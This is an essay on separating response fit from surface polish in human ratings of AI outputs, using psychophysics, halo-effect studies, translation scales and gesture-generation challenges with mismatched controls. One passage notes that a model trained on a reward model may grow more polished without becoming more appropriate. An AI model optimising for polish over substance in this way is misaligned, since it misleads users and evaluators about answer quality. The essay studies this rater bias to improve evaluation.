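# Separating response appropriateness from surface quality in human ratings of AI outputs: factorial designs from psychophysics

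## What a preference rating mixes together

Developers of AI systems often ask people to type a request, read two answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers and researchers collect these choices by the hundred thousand, use them to rank competing models and train new ones, and commonly treat the winning answer as the better one. But people may prefer an answer because it deals with their request, or because it reads smoothly, runs long or looks tidy on the screen, and the recorded choice is the same either way. Psychologists who study perception have worked on problems of this kind since the nineteenth century, and many of their experimental designs carry over to AI outputs.

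### A good answer to the wrong question

In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) studied how listeners react when a speaker answers a different question from the one asked. In one of their four studies, 275 people watched a clip from a mock political debate in which the speaker always gave the same answer, about universal health care. One group heard a question about health care before the answer. A second group heard a question about illegal drugs, so they got a well-delivered answer to the wrong question. A third group heard the health care question and the same answer, but with pauses, "um"s and "uh"s.

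Listeners then rated the speaker from 1 to 6 on trust, liking, honesty and capability. Rogers and Norton found an average of 3.31 for a fluent answer to the right question, 3.24 for a fluent answer to the wrong question, and 2.78 for a stumbling answer to the right question. The difference between the two fluent answers was well within chance. A speaker can therefore be rated lower for a stumbling answer to the right question than for a fluent answer to a different one. Because listeners rated the speaker and not the answer, these results don't show that they thought the dodge was a better reply.

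Many listeners had forgotten the question, so they could not judge whether the answer fit it. In a further study, only 39% of those who heard the dodge could pick out the original question from four options, compared with 88% when the experimenters kept the question's text on the screen during the answer.

### Fit, surface, truth and helpfulness

Appropriateness, or fit, is how well an output suits the particular input it answers, so a rater can't judge it without seeing the input. Surface quality covers the properties a rater can judge from the output alone, such as fluency, length, formatting, tone or smooth motion.

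The distinction follows Kucherenko, Wolfert and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge*, who compared systems that animate a virtual character's gestures to go with recorded speech. They measured how human the movement looked by showing raters silent videos, but had to include the speech to measure appropriateness. They point out that other fields make the same distinction. A common measure of image quality ignores the prompt, so it would miss an image generator that drew an ant when asked for an elephant. Speech synthesis shows that either fit or surface quality can be high when the other is low. A synthesiser can produce clean, natural-sounding babble, while older rule-based synthesisers can be perfectly intelligible and sound nothing like a person.

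Appropriateness and surface quality are both distinct from factual correctness. Shimorina and Belz (2021), in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*, a template for recording how researchers ran a human evaluation, ask whether raters judge each output in its own right, relative to the input, or relative to something outside the system. They put factual accuracy in the last group because checking it requires knowledge about the world. For example, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true but doesn't help someone who asked how to boil an egg, while "Sydney" addresses a question about Australia's capital but is false.

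Helpfulness is an overall judgment that combines fit, truth, readability and the user's own purposes. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of raters score AI responses for overall quality and another group mark specific errors. Refusals to answer lowered the overall scores most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered them much less. The raters who marked errors also had trouble keeping the criteria apart. Hosking and colleagues included some responses written for a different request, which raters correctly marked as irrelevant but also marked as less factual, although the instructions had asked them to judge factuality in absolute terms.

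### From choices to rankings and reward models

Preference data are records of which of two or more outputs people chose. A large public source is Arena, a website where users type a prompt, see answers from two randomly assigned, unnamed models, and vote for one, declare a tie or reject both. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed 128,317 of these comparisons, and in about a third of them the user chose no winner.

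To turn votes into a ranking, analysts usually fit the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every competitor a score r, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Only gaps matter, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and analysts can choose any scale for publication. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) fitted the model to about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. They set the average score at 1000 and stretched the scale so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

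A reward model is a model trained on preference data to score outputs, and its scores then guide the training of another model. Here the score belongs to one response y to one prompt x, written r(x, y), instead of to a competitor. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)* gives the standard recipe. Take the Bradley-Terry formula, put in the scores of the response people chose and the one they rejected, and adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair this means minimising

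−log( 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)))] )

*From Approximation to Emergence (2026)* points out that this is logistic regression on score differences and calls the result a "proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device."

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* lists the assumptions behind the recipe and notes that they often fail in practice. The most relevant one here is that a single number determines each preference, with no separate dimensions. That number combines everything that influenced the rater's choice. If raters reward polish, the score will tend to rise with polish, and a model trained to raise its score will become more polished whether or not its answers become more appropriate.

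### Why the choice does not show its cause

Suppose, for simplicity, that a response's total score is its fit score plus its surface quality score. Response A beats response B 73% of the time, so the gap between their totals is 1. A could be ahead by 1 on fit and level on surface quality, or it could be behind by 0.5 on fit and ahead by 1.5 on surface quality. In the second case, the response that fits worse wins because of its surface quality. Asking ten thousand more people about the same pair would measure the gap more precisely, but it wouldn't show how much of the gap comes from fit and how much from surface quality.

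Votes on many different pairs can help separate the two properties, provided they don't rise and fall together, but they often do. *JudgmentBench (2026)*, a comparison of two ways of judging quality, generated outputs at several levels of quality for 30 tasks. In 99.3% of the human comparisons, the better output was also the longer one, so a rater who always chose the longer output would have been right almost every time. The actual raters picked the better output 66.9% of the time, and we can't tell from their votes alone how many of those picks were due to length.

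Length is a confound in these data, meaning that it varies together with the factor under study, so an analyst can mistake its effect for that factor's. Confounds can also come from outside the text. Response speed may be one, since *compar:IA (2026)*, a description of the French platform, warns that users may take a quick response to be more fluent or reliable. User expertise may be another. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment (2025)* describes how it can affect both which responses a user gets to compare and which one the user picks. For example, experts might write technical prompts that draw long answers, and choose among those answers for reasons of their own. An analyst who pooled all users' votes could easily attribute the experts' choices to length.

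*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons (2026)* shows that when a person's priorities are perfectly inseparable, the usual local pairwise comparisons cannot identify them, however many are collected. Researchers then need to ask richer questions.

### Holding, crossing and adjusting

Psychophysics, which Gustav Fechner founded in 1860, is the measurement of how physical stimuli become perceptions and judgements. Experimenters vary one or more dimensions of a stimulus and record how people's judgements change. They have long known that one attribute can affect judgements of another. For example, people who lift two boxes of equal weight but unequal size usually report that the smaller one is heavier. Experimenters have to build such boxes to show this effect, because bigger boxes usually weigh more.

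Kucherenko and colleagues report that the simplest approach, telling raters to ignore the polish of AI outputs, failed in an earlier round of their gesture challenge. That leaves three basic methods. One is to hold a factor fixed. If both outputs in a pair are equally polished, polish cannot explain why raters prefer one of them. But the result applies only to that level of polish, and the experimenter doesn't learn how polish affects ratings.

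A crossed, or factorial, design combines every level of one factor with every level of another. In the smallest version, raters see polished outputs that fit the request, polished outputs that don't, plain outputs that fit, and plain outputs that don't. Because the two factors no longer vary together, the experimenter can measure both. But it is hard to change one property of a text without changing others. *JudgmentBench* had raters judge pairs again after reversing which output was longer, and acknowledges that rewriting the outputs to a word count may also have changed their quality.

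The remaining option is to adjust for the unwanted factor afterwards by adding it to the statistical model of existing votes. Some leaderboards now do this for length and formatting. It needs no new raters, but it corrects only for factors the analyst measured. It can also barely separate length from quality when the better output is the longer one 99.3% of the time.

The debate experiment is most of a crossed design. Its average ratings fill three cells of a two-by-two table:

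| | Answers the question asked | Answers a similar question |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent delivery | 3.31 | 3.24 |
| Stumbling delivery | 2.78 | not run |

The main effect of a factor is the average difference it makes across the levels of the other factor. An interaction is present when the difference one factor makes depends on the level of the other. Calculating either requires the fourth cell, which is missing. Fluency adds 3.31 − 2.78 = 0.53 to the rating when the response answers the right question, and answering the right question adds 3.31 − 3.24 = 0.07 when the delivery is fluent. If each factor adds the same amount at both levels of the other, the missing rating would be 3.24 − 0.53 = 2.71, the main effects would be 0.53 for fluency and 0.07 for fit, and there would be no interaction.

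If the missing rating had been 2.01, answering the right question would raise a stumbling speaker's rating by 2.78 − 2.01 = 0.77, but a fluent speaker's by only 0.07. The interaction, which is the difference between these two effects, would be 0.70. The main effect of fit, which is their average, would be 0.42 and would describe neither group well. Listeners would be penalizing stumbling speakers for a dodge they mostly overlook in fluent ones. The three cells that Rogers and Norton ran are equally compatible with this pattern and the additive one.

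The size of an effect depends on how big a change the experimenter made, and a question about drugs is not very far from one about health care. The difference between 0.53 and 0.07 therefore doesn't show that listeners care more about delivery than about relevance. In another of the studies, the speaker gave the health care answer to a question about the War on Terror, and his rating fell to 2.75, from 3.46 for answering the question asked.

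The same caution applies to votes on AI responses, where whether accuracy or length matters more depends on which differences in each are compared. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that, with an average user, a response one standard deviation longer than an otherwise similar rival wins 60% of the time, while a response with a perfect accuracy score, as graded by another AI model, beats one scored 7 out of 10 in 57% of cases, and one scored 7 beats one scored 3 in 73%.

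### Where surface ends

Length and tone, treated so far as surface qualities because they can be judged without seeing the prompt, also affect appropriateness when the prompt asks for a short answer or a formal letter, as prompts often do. Hosking and colleagues' list of errors defines a formatting error as a failure to meet the format or length requirements *in the prompt*, which makes it a matter of fit. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, catalogue 111 criteria that researchers use to evaluate language systems, some of which score how closely an output matches the level of a property specified in the input. A criterion's name is little help in telling whether it measures surface quality or fit. Belz and colleagues cite three papers that all report "fluency", which meant grammar in one and grammar together with logic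 in another.

Unstated preferences are harder to account for than explicit requests. Users often want a certain length or tone without saying so, and their preferences differ. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that, for a user with average tastes, a response with a table beats an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, yet 42% of users prefer the version without the table. They also estimate that about 46% of users dislike emoji and only 9% prefer shorter responses. The advantage of longer responses varies with the kind of prompt, with their win rate rising from 60% to 66% in one comparison.

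Researchers disagree about whether to call surface traits biases. *EVALUESTEER (2025)*, a test of whether reward models can adapt to individual users, describes verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth as traits that bias people's preferences, but it also builds user profiles in which users prefer those same traits. Zilinskas and colleagues do not treat length as only a bias, because a longer answer may be more complete.

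One could give up on the distinction at this point, but I think that would be too quick.

The definitions still let researchers sort judgements by whether the rater needs the input to make them. A rater can tell that a response is four hundred words long without seeing the request, but needs the request to judge whether that is too long. Length can therefore enter a study both as a surface property and as part of fit, and researchers can measure both if they tell raters which one they are asking about.

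The test doesn't specify what counts as the input. If the input is only the prompt, a reader's dislike of emoji is a reaction to surface quality, but if it also includes what the system knows about that reader, the same emoji makes the response a poor fit. Researchers have to choose a definition before they collect ratings, because a vote against the emoji looks the same in the data either way.

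## Asking raters to score fit and polish separately

Once researchers have decided what counts as the input, the easiest way to measure fit is to ask raters about it directly. Researchers can provide separate scales for fit and surface quality, or ask only about fit and tell raters to ignore surface quality. Both approaches assume that people can judge one attribute without being influenced by the other. In studies of animation, translation and text generation, raters have done this badly when judging fit and rather better when judging surface quality.

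### Unrelated gestures in second place

In *A Large, Crowdsourced Evaluation of Gesture Generation Systems on Common Data*, Kucherenko, Jonell and colleagues (2021) describe the first round of their GENEA gesture challenge, which began in 2020. Five teams worked from the same recordings, about four hours of one actor talking, and the organisers showed all the results on the same avatar so that only the motion differed. For comparison, they added two previously published systems and the actor's own motion-captured gestures.

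They also shuffled the actor's real gestures among the speech clips so that no clip kept its own. This technique, called mismatching, pairs an output with an input it was not made for, as a comparison for the original pairing. The shuffled gestures looked as human as the unshuffled ones because they were the same recordings, but they had nothing to do with the words, so they were supposed to mark the bottom of the scale for fit.

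The organisers ran two studies with 125 raters each. In one, raters watched silent videos and answered "How human-like does the gesture motion appear?" In the other, they heard the speech, answered "How appropriate are the gestures for the speech?" and were told to disregard the quality of the motion. Each page showed several versions of the same clip, and raters scored each one from 0 to 100. The median scores were as follows.

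| Motion | Human-likeness (silent) | Appropriateness (with speech) |
|---|---|---|
| Actor's gestures, own speech | 72 | 81 |
| Actor's gestures, unrelated speech | same recordings | 56 |
| Team system SC | 57 | 50 |
| Team system SD | 60 | 49 |
| Team system SE | 49 | 47 |
| Team system SB | 52 | 43 |
| Published system, audio only | 46 | 40 |
| Published system, transcript only | 55 | 38 |
| Team system SA | 38 | 35 |

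Raters did respond to fit, since the same gestures scored 25 points higher with their own speech than with unrelated speech. But 56 was still the second-highest score. Every system that had used the speech to produce its gestures got a lower median, for suiting that speech, than gestures that ignored it altogether. (In one place the organisers' later report calls this a tie for second, which is hardly better for a condition that should have come last.)

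Kucherenko and colleagues thought that motion quality had probably affected the appropriateness scores despite the instruction. But they also suggested that fit may be harder for a system to learn than human-like motion, in which case the synthetic gestures may have deserved their low scores. They noted that their question covered both rhythm and meaning, so nobody can tell which of the two raters had in mind. Because a system that used only the audio scored fairly well, they suspected that the ratings didn't reflect whether gestures suited what the actor was saying.

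In their report on the 2022 challenge, Kucherenko and colleagues reanalysed the 2020 data clip by clip and found a correlation of 0.51 between a clip's average human-likeness and its average appropriateness. The square of 0.51 is about a quarter, so how human-like a clip looked with the sound off predicts about a quarter of the variation in how well raters thought it suited the speech. In 2022, when the organisers dropped the instruction and gave raters a different task, the corresponding correlations were 0.26 and 0.32.

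The two sets of 2020 scores came from separate studies, so the correlation can't come from people giving similar numbers on neighbouring scales. Raters scored human-likeness with the sound off, so the speech couldn't affect those scores. Human-likeness can't be kept out of the appropriateness scores in the same way, because raters have to watch the gestures to judge whether they suit the speech.

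### The halo effect

Edward Thorndike described this kind of leak in 1920, when he gave the name "halo effect" to the influence of an overall impression on judgements of particular attributes. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) tested whether it occurs even when people have enough information to judge the attribute on its own.

They showed 118 students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian college instructor who spoke English with a marked accent. Half the students saw him play a warm teacher who enjoyed class discussion and trusted his students. The other half saw him play a cold one who set weekly quizzes because he thought students would not otherwise do the reading. The students then rated how much they would like him, and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

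On an eight-point scale, students' average liking for the man was 5.48 in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold version found it irritating, although he was the same man in both. The results for his mannerisms were similar. About half the warm group found his accent appealing, while the cold group overwhelmingly found it irritating.

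The teacher might have smiled more when he was playing the warm role. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the interviews without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost identically in the two versions. This answers the objection for those two attributes, but not for his accent, which he may have softened in the warm role.

The students were unaware of this. When the experimenters asked 34 of them whether their liking for the teacher had influenced their other ratings, most said it had not, and many still said so when questioned further. The experimenters asked another 56 whether the influence had run the other way, from their other ratings to their liking. Those who had seen the cold version said that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, which is close to the opposite of what the experiment showed.

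This experiment suggests why the GENEA instruction had so little effect. Raters can correct for an influence only if they notice it, and these students sincerely denied an influence that was clear in their own ratings. The evidence is indirect, because nobody told the students to ignore the teacher's warmth.

Nisbett and Wilson also warn against inferring a halo effect from a correlation. People may rate the same individuals as both pleasant and good-looking because pleasant people really are better looking on average. Nisbett and Wilson avoided this problem by keeping the man's looks the same while changing his manner. Most studies that ask for two scores per output have no such control, and research on machine translation shows that their results are hard to interpret.

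### Adequacy and fluency in machine translation

The best-known pair of scales for fit and surface quality comes from an American government research programme on machine translation in the early 1990s. According to *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994), the programme first used panels of professional translators, who graded machine translations as if a person had written them. The panels were hard to assemble, and their members struggled to agree. The programme replaced them with ordinary English speakers, who made two simpler judgements. For *adequacy*, they judged how much of the information in each short fragment of a professional translation appeared in the machine translation. For *fluency*, they judged whether each sentence of the machine translation read like good English, without referring to the professional translation.

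The same people did both tasks, fluency first. They got written examples arranged from good to bad, and a practice text before each task.

One result from January 1994 hints that adequacy scores may have depended on more than content. Among the systems translating from Japanese, LINGSTAT scored lowest on both fluency (0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1) and adequacy (0.15). Yet it came first on a comprehension test, where its readers answered 51% of the questions correctly, against 39% for the lowest system. I wouldn't put much weight on this result, because it comes from one system and the test asked only six questions about each passage.

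By 2007 adequacy and fluency were the most widely used scales in machine translation evaluation, and their users had dropped one of the original precautions. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) describes a competition in which judges gave both scores with the source sentence and a reference translation on the screen. They rated adequacy by how much of the meaning came through, from 5 ("All") to 1 ("None"), and fluency from "Flawless English" to "Incomprehensible."

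The adequacy and fluency scales ranked the systems in nearly the same order. The rank correlation between them ran from 0.71 to 1.00 in the twelve contests for which Callison-Burch and colleagues give figures, and it was at least 0.88 in nine. They concluded that people have a hard time separating the two, and that the distinction itself "might be false."

The correlations don't fully support that conclusion. Each contest had only five to eight systems, and one entrant came last on both scales in nine of the ten contests it entered. A system that does badly on both scales raises the correlation whether or not judges can tell meaning from style.

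A high correlation between two ratings also doesn't prove that raters confused the two qualities. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy and fluency rise together across a whole corpus but trade off among translations of the same source segment. As an invented example, suppose a judge keeps accuracy and fluency perfectly separate. The judge scores two translations of an easy sentence 5 and 4 for accuracy and 4 and 5 for fluency, and two translations of a hard sentence 2 and 1 for accuracy and 1 and 2 for fluency. Within each sentence the more accurate translation is the less fluent one, but across all four translations the correlation is +0.8, because the easy sentence's translations score higher on both scales.

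Disagreement between judges did more to discredit the scales. Two judges scoring the same translation gave it the same adequacy score only 38% of the time, and the same fluency score 40% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance and runs from 0 for chance-level agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.23 for adequacy and 0.25 for fluency. When judges ranked whole translations from best to worst instead, kappa rose to 0.37 and the time per sentence fell from 26 seconds to 20. Callison-Burch and colleagues blamed the lack of guidance, since nobody had told judges how to quantify meaning or how many grammatical errors separate one level of fluency from the next. They recommended replacing the scales with ranking.

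Ranking improved agreement but no longer separated fit from polish. Judges had to rank translations from "best to worst" with no criterion for "best", so their rankings expressed an overall preference, like a vote for one of two chatbot answers.

### What changed when researchers asked separately

In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) tested whether the collection method affects the scores. They took 100 outputs from each of three systems that turn structured data into sentences, and had three crowd workers rate each output for *informativeness* (does it give all the useful information in the data?), *naturalness* (could a native speaker have produced it?) and overall *quality*. In one version, workers saw the data and gave all three ratings in a single task. In the other, each rating was a separate task, and workers rating naturalness didn't see the data.

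The researchers repeated this with an ordinary six-point scale, magnitude estimation, and their own method, RankME. In magnitude estimation, raters score a sentence relative to a reference sentence that has a fixed score, doubling that score if the sentence seems twice as good. In RankME, raters do this for all the competing outputs together. Each cell below gives the correlation when raters scored everything in one task, followed by the correlation when the tasks were separate.

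| Criteria | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | 0.54 → −0.01 | 0.44 → −0.03 | 0.28 → −0.04 |
| Informativeness and quality | 0.00 → 0.54 | 0.48 → 0.71 | 0.55 → 0.74 |
| Naturalness and informativeness | 0.15 → −0.18 | 0.03 → −0.07 | 0.09 → −0.08 |

The top row stands out, and Novikova and colleagues conclude that separate collection can minimise the correlation between criteria. The original correlation of 0.54 does look like a halo. In the single task, different workers hardly agreed about naturalness or quality (agreement of 0.07 and 0.02, where 1 is perfect), so the correlation is unlikely to come from the sentences. More probably, each worker formed a private impression and entered it for both criteria, or some workers gave higher marks than others.

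It is less clear that the experiment shows how to separate fit from polish. Only the bottom row, naturalness and informativeness, compares the two directly, and its correlations were small to begin with. The researchers defined quality for the workers as including fluency, so a correlation of about zero between naturalness and quality is odd. It may mean that workers who could see the data judged quality almost entirely by whether the facts were right.

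The experimenters also changed two things at once by splitting the tasks and hiding the data from the naturalness raters. A crossed design, with the data both shown and hidden in each task arrangement, would have separated the two effects. In the middle row, informativeness and quality also became separate tasks, but raters saw the data in both, and the correlation between the two ratings rose. Novikova and colleagues attribute the high correlation to the visible data. If they are right, hiding the data did more than splitting the tasks to separate naturalness from the other ratings.

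*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a larger use of the method, in a competition where crowd workers ranked the outputs of 20 systems and a baseline, five at a time. In separate tasks, they ranked naturalness with the data hidden and quality with the data shown. The naturalness rankings gave the organisers a clean measure of surface quality, but they had no separate measure of fit because "quality" again covered both fit and surface quality.

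### Where separate scales still help

Separate scores can still show what is wrong with a system. In GENEA 2020, the system that worked only from the transcript beat four of the other six synthetic systems on human-likeness but came second to last on appropriateness. A single overall score would have hidden this difference from its developers. Narrower questions can reveal more. When Novikova and colleagues split informativeness into information a system left out and information it added, a different system came first on each.

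Hiding the input is the best-supported precaution when raters judge surface quality. Kucherenko and colleagues give a perceptual reason for it as well as the obvious one. In the McGurk effect, changing the lip movements shown with the same audio changes the speech sound people hear. Similar effects occur with gestures, so the same motion may look different depending on the accompanying speech. For text, hiding the input means showing the answer without the prompt, which protects less because readers can often guess the prompt from the answer.

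Using different raters for each question removes another source of the halo effect, since nobody can carry an impression from one scale to the other. GENEA 2020 nearly did this, but it let the same person take part in both studies. Separate raters don't prevent a halo that forms while someone is judging fit, which is why the unrelated gestures could still score so well.

Worked examples address the complaint that raters have to invent their own standards. White and colleagues used practice texts to make raters more consistent. Keeping polish out of adequacy scores is a different aim, and for that the examples should include a fluent sentence that loses the meaning and a clumsy one that keeps it. If the examples ran from good on both scales to bad on both, raters would learn to expect the two scores to go together.

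### A mismatched item as the test

The correlation between fit and polish scores is a poor guide to whether raters have judged the two separately. It may be low only because the ratings are noisy, or high because some outputs really are better in both respects. Researchers need to detect contamination, the effect that a factor raters should ignore has on their judgement of something else. Including outputs whose fit is known in advance helps them detect it.

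Mismatched outputs can test whether the fit scale measures fit. The researcher shuffles some polished outputs so that each is paired with another's input, mixes them unmarked with the rest, and has raters score everything for fit. If the shuffled outputs score well, the scale is measuring something other than fit. This is especially clear if they score higher than correctly matched but less polished responses, as the unrelated gestures did in 2020.

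The shuffled outputs have to be hard enough to spot. Raters would easily notice an answer about tax law given to someone who had asked for a recipe, so its low score would be little guide to how they handle closer cases. The debate viewers overlooked a switch from illegal drugs to health care, which suggests that an answer to a related question makes a more demanding test. Mismatched gestures can instead be too hard to spot, because many movements suit almost any speech to some degree. Kucherenko and colleagues mention earlier work on other data in which synthetic gestures did beat mismatched ones, and suggest that those recordings may have contained more pauses, which would make a mismatch easier to see.

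The GENEA 2020 organisers shuffled only the most natural motion. If they had also shuffled the gestures of the least human-like system, they could have compared two sets of gestures that were equally unrelated to the speech and differed only in how they looked. Any gap between their appropriateness scores would have estimated how much the look of the motion contaminated those scores. The organisers similarly advised that future rounds compare matched and mismatched motion from every entrant.

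## Testing whether a response fits its own prompt better than another

In the 2022 challenge, the GENEA organisers followed their own earlier advice and stopped asking raters to score how well gestures suited the speech. Instead, raters watched two videos with the same speech and with motion from the same system, and picked the one where the motion matched the speech better. The system had generated one motion for that speech and the other for different speech. Because each system's motion was compared only with other motion from the same system, moving more smoothly than other systems gave it no advantage.

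### Each system against itself

For *The GENEA Challenge 2022* (Yoon, Viegas and colleagues, 2022), ten teams trained systems on 18 hours of motion capture from people in conversation. Teams could animate the whole body, the upper body, or both in separate entries.

1. They chose 48 stretches of speech, each more or less a complete phrase and about nine and a half seconds long on average.
2. They took the motion that a system had generated for each stretch.
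3. They shuffled that system's 48 motion clips so that none stayed with its own speech. If the new speech was longer or shorter, they took a longer or shorter piece of motion, but it still began at the start of a phrase.
4. They showed raters the original clip and the shuffled clip side by side with the same speech, and randomised which was on the left.
5. Raters chose the character whose motion best matched the speech, "both in terms of rhythm and intonation and in terms of meaning", or answered that the two were equal.

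The human recordings went through the same steps as the systems' outputs. Jonell and colleagues had piloted the method on facial gestures in 2020.

Each system's result is its *matched preference rate*, the share of judgements that favour the true pairing over the mismatched one, with ties split equally. For the human full-body recordings, raters chose the matched motion 590 times and the mismatched motion 163 times, and they called 138 pairs equal. The rate is therefore

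(590 + 138/2) / (590 + 138 + 163) = 659 / 891 = 74.0%

A system that ignored the speech would score about 50%, because neither of its clips would be more related to the speech than the other. The shuffled human gestures that came second in 2020 would also score about 50%.

Yoon and colleagues consider 74% a good score for real gestures, because people find mismatched gestures hard to spot when the character is speaking in both clips. Starting both clips at the beginning of a phrase also made them look more alike. A system's score is therefore best compared with the score for real gestures as well as with 50%.

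The full-body results include some sharp contrasts between human-likeness, which raters again judged with the sound off, and fit.

| Motion | Median human-likeness | Matched / tie / mismatched | Matched preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 70 | 590 / 138 / 163 | 74.0% |
| System FSH | 36 | 445 / 166 / 262 | 60.5% |
| System FSA | 71 | 393 / 216 / 269 | 57.1% |
| System FSC | 53 | 347 / 237 / 295 | 53.0% |
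| Text-only baseline | 27.5 | 278 / 362 / 250 | 51.6% |
| System FSD | 34 | 329 / 256 / 302 | 51.5% |

All nine synthetic systems scored between 51.5% and 60.5% for fit. On human-likeness, FSA scored slightly but statistically significantly higher than the human recordings. The recordings were an easier target than a real person, because the motion capture had trouble with fingers and the avatar had no eyes or mouth. Yet FSA's score for fit was only 30% of the way from chance to the human score, while FSH, which looked much less human, was 44% of the way.

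The new method was less sensitive than the old rating scale. The ten full-body conditions form 45 pairs, and the organisers found significant differences in human-likeness in 40 of them. They found significant differences in fit in only 13, nine of which were between the human recordings and each of the synthetic systems. Four of the nine synthetic systems did not differ significantly from chance. Yoon and colleagues accepted this lower sensitivity in return for less bias, which seems right to me given the 2020 results, but lower sensitivity means that these studies need many judgements.

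The treatment of ties also affects the results. In the upper-body study, raters preferred the matched motion of the system USL 282 times and the mismatched motion 159 times, but called 548 pairs equal. With ties split equally, its matched preference rate was 56.2%, behind system USQ at 59.7%. Dropping the ties would have raised USL to 63.9% (282/441) and USQ to 61.9% (504/814), putting USL first among the synthetic systems. Kucherenko and colleagues link ties to systems that barely move, which give raters little to compare. Splitting the ties measures how often a system's motion visibly fits the speech, while dropping them measures how well it fits when raters see a difference. Readers can calculate either rate if researchers publish all three counts.

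### Clips that look better than their neighbours

Comparing two clips from the same system equalises motion quality only on average. One clip may contain a glitch while the other is flawless, and raters may pick the flawless one regardless of which speech it belongs to.

The correlations of 0.26 and 0.32 between clips' human-likeness and appropriateness in 2022 suggest that some of this happened. However, one rating now predicted only 7% to 10% of the variation in the other, down from about a quarter in 2020. Some of the remaining link may be genuine, but Kucherenko and colleagues also found that differences in human-likeness between clips helped explain raters' choices whether or not the more human-like clip was the matched one.

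Differences in how good the motion clips look cancel out in an average of ratings, because each clip appears both with its own speech and with someone else's. In choices between clips, however, these differences pull the result towards 50%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if fit gives the matched clip an advantage of 1, it wins 73% of the time when both clips look equally good. If the matched clip looks better by 2 in one pair and worse by 2 in another, it wins 95% of the time in the first pair and 27% in the second, for an average of 61%. A system whose motion quality varies between clips can therefore seem less responsive to speech than it is.

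### Swapping the conversation partner

The same idea works for other parts of the input. *The GENEA Challenge 2023* (Kucherenko, Woo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a character's movements suited the person it was talking to as well as its own speech.

For the character's own speech, they kept the 2022 method but let raters say whether one video was slightly or clearly better. They scored the answers from −2 (mismatched clearly better) to 2 (matched clearly better). Human recordings averaged 0.81. The best of the 14 synthetic systems averaged 0.39, equivalent to preferring the matched video 62% of the time. Two systems were indistinguishable from chance.

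To test whether motion fit the conversation partner, the organisers chose 29 moments when the partner was talking and the character was listening and visibly reacting, for example by nodding. They made a second version of each moment that kept the character's own audio but replaced the partner's speech and movements with those from another conversation. Shuffling finished clips would not have been enough, because the motion would no longer fit the character's own speech either. Each system generated motion for both versions. Raters then saw two videos of the original conversation, with the same partner and sound, which differed only in whether the system had generated the character's motion in response to that partner or to the substitute.

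The effects were tiny. The best system averaged 0.09, and a baseline that took no account of the partner averaged −0.01, as it should. Three systems were significantly above chance and two were significantly below it, with no correction for the number of tests. Fewer than one in 14 would normally cross that threshold by luck, so some systems probably did respond to the partner. (The human recordings averaged 0.63, but this figure isn't comparable. Nobody could record the same person reacting to a substitute partner, so the organisers had to use motion from another moment, which didn't fit the character's own speech either.)

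Two systems scored below chance. A system that ignores its partner should score zero, so a reliably negative score means that the partner's behaviour affected the motion but made it less suitable. One of these two systems had the highest score of all for fitting its own speech. The other averaged −0.21, the largest effect of any synthetic system in the partner study, and Kucherenko and colleagues could not explain why.

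### The same motion with different speech

Researchers outside the challenges were slow to adopt mismatching. Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation*, reviewed 26 papers on gesture systems from leading graphics and computer vision conferences since 2023. None used mismatching, or any other control for motion quality, when measuring how well gestures fit the speech. The usual approach was to show raters the same kind of videos for both motion quality and fit and change only the question, much as GENEA had done in 2020.

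*Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* (Nagy, Voss and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a permanent public ranking, noted that differences in human-likeness between the matched and mismatched clips could still affect raters' choices. A year later, Nagy and colleagues also addressed this problem by keeping the motion and swapping the sound. Raters see the same animation twice, once with its own speech and once with other speech, and answer "In which video do the character's movements fit the speech better?" Any glitch in the animation appears in both videos, so it can't favour either.

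The two videos still differ in their speech, and raters might prefer a pleasant voice or an interesting sentence. The researchers therefore used the same speaker's voice in both videos and made every stretch of speech appear equally often as the match and the mismatch, so that none systematically favours the matched side. By the arithmetic above, a very appealing sentence could still move scores towards 50%, but two sentences in one voice probably differ less in appeal than a smooth clip and a broken one.

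The evaluation covered six published systems on 108 stretches of speech, using motion supplied by each system's original developers. More than 600 raters gave over 16,000 votes across two studies, one on how well the motion fit the speech and one on how realistic it looked with the sound off. In the fit study, a tie counted as half a win and a clear preference counted twice as much as a slight one. The scores are therefore not exactly the rate at which raters preferred the matched motion, although 50% is still chance.

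The supplement to *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* gives updated scores, based on the 20,000 votes collected by April 2026, and includes a seventh system, Seamless. Realism is scored on a Bradley-Terry scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a pairwise comparison.

| Motion | Realism | Fit to speech |
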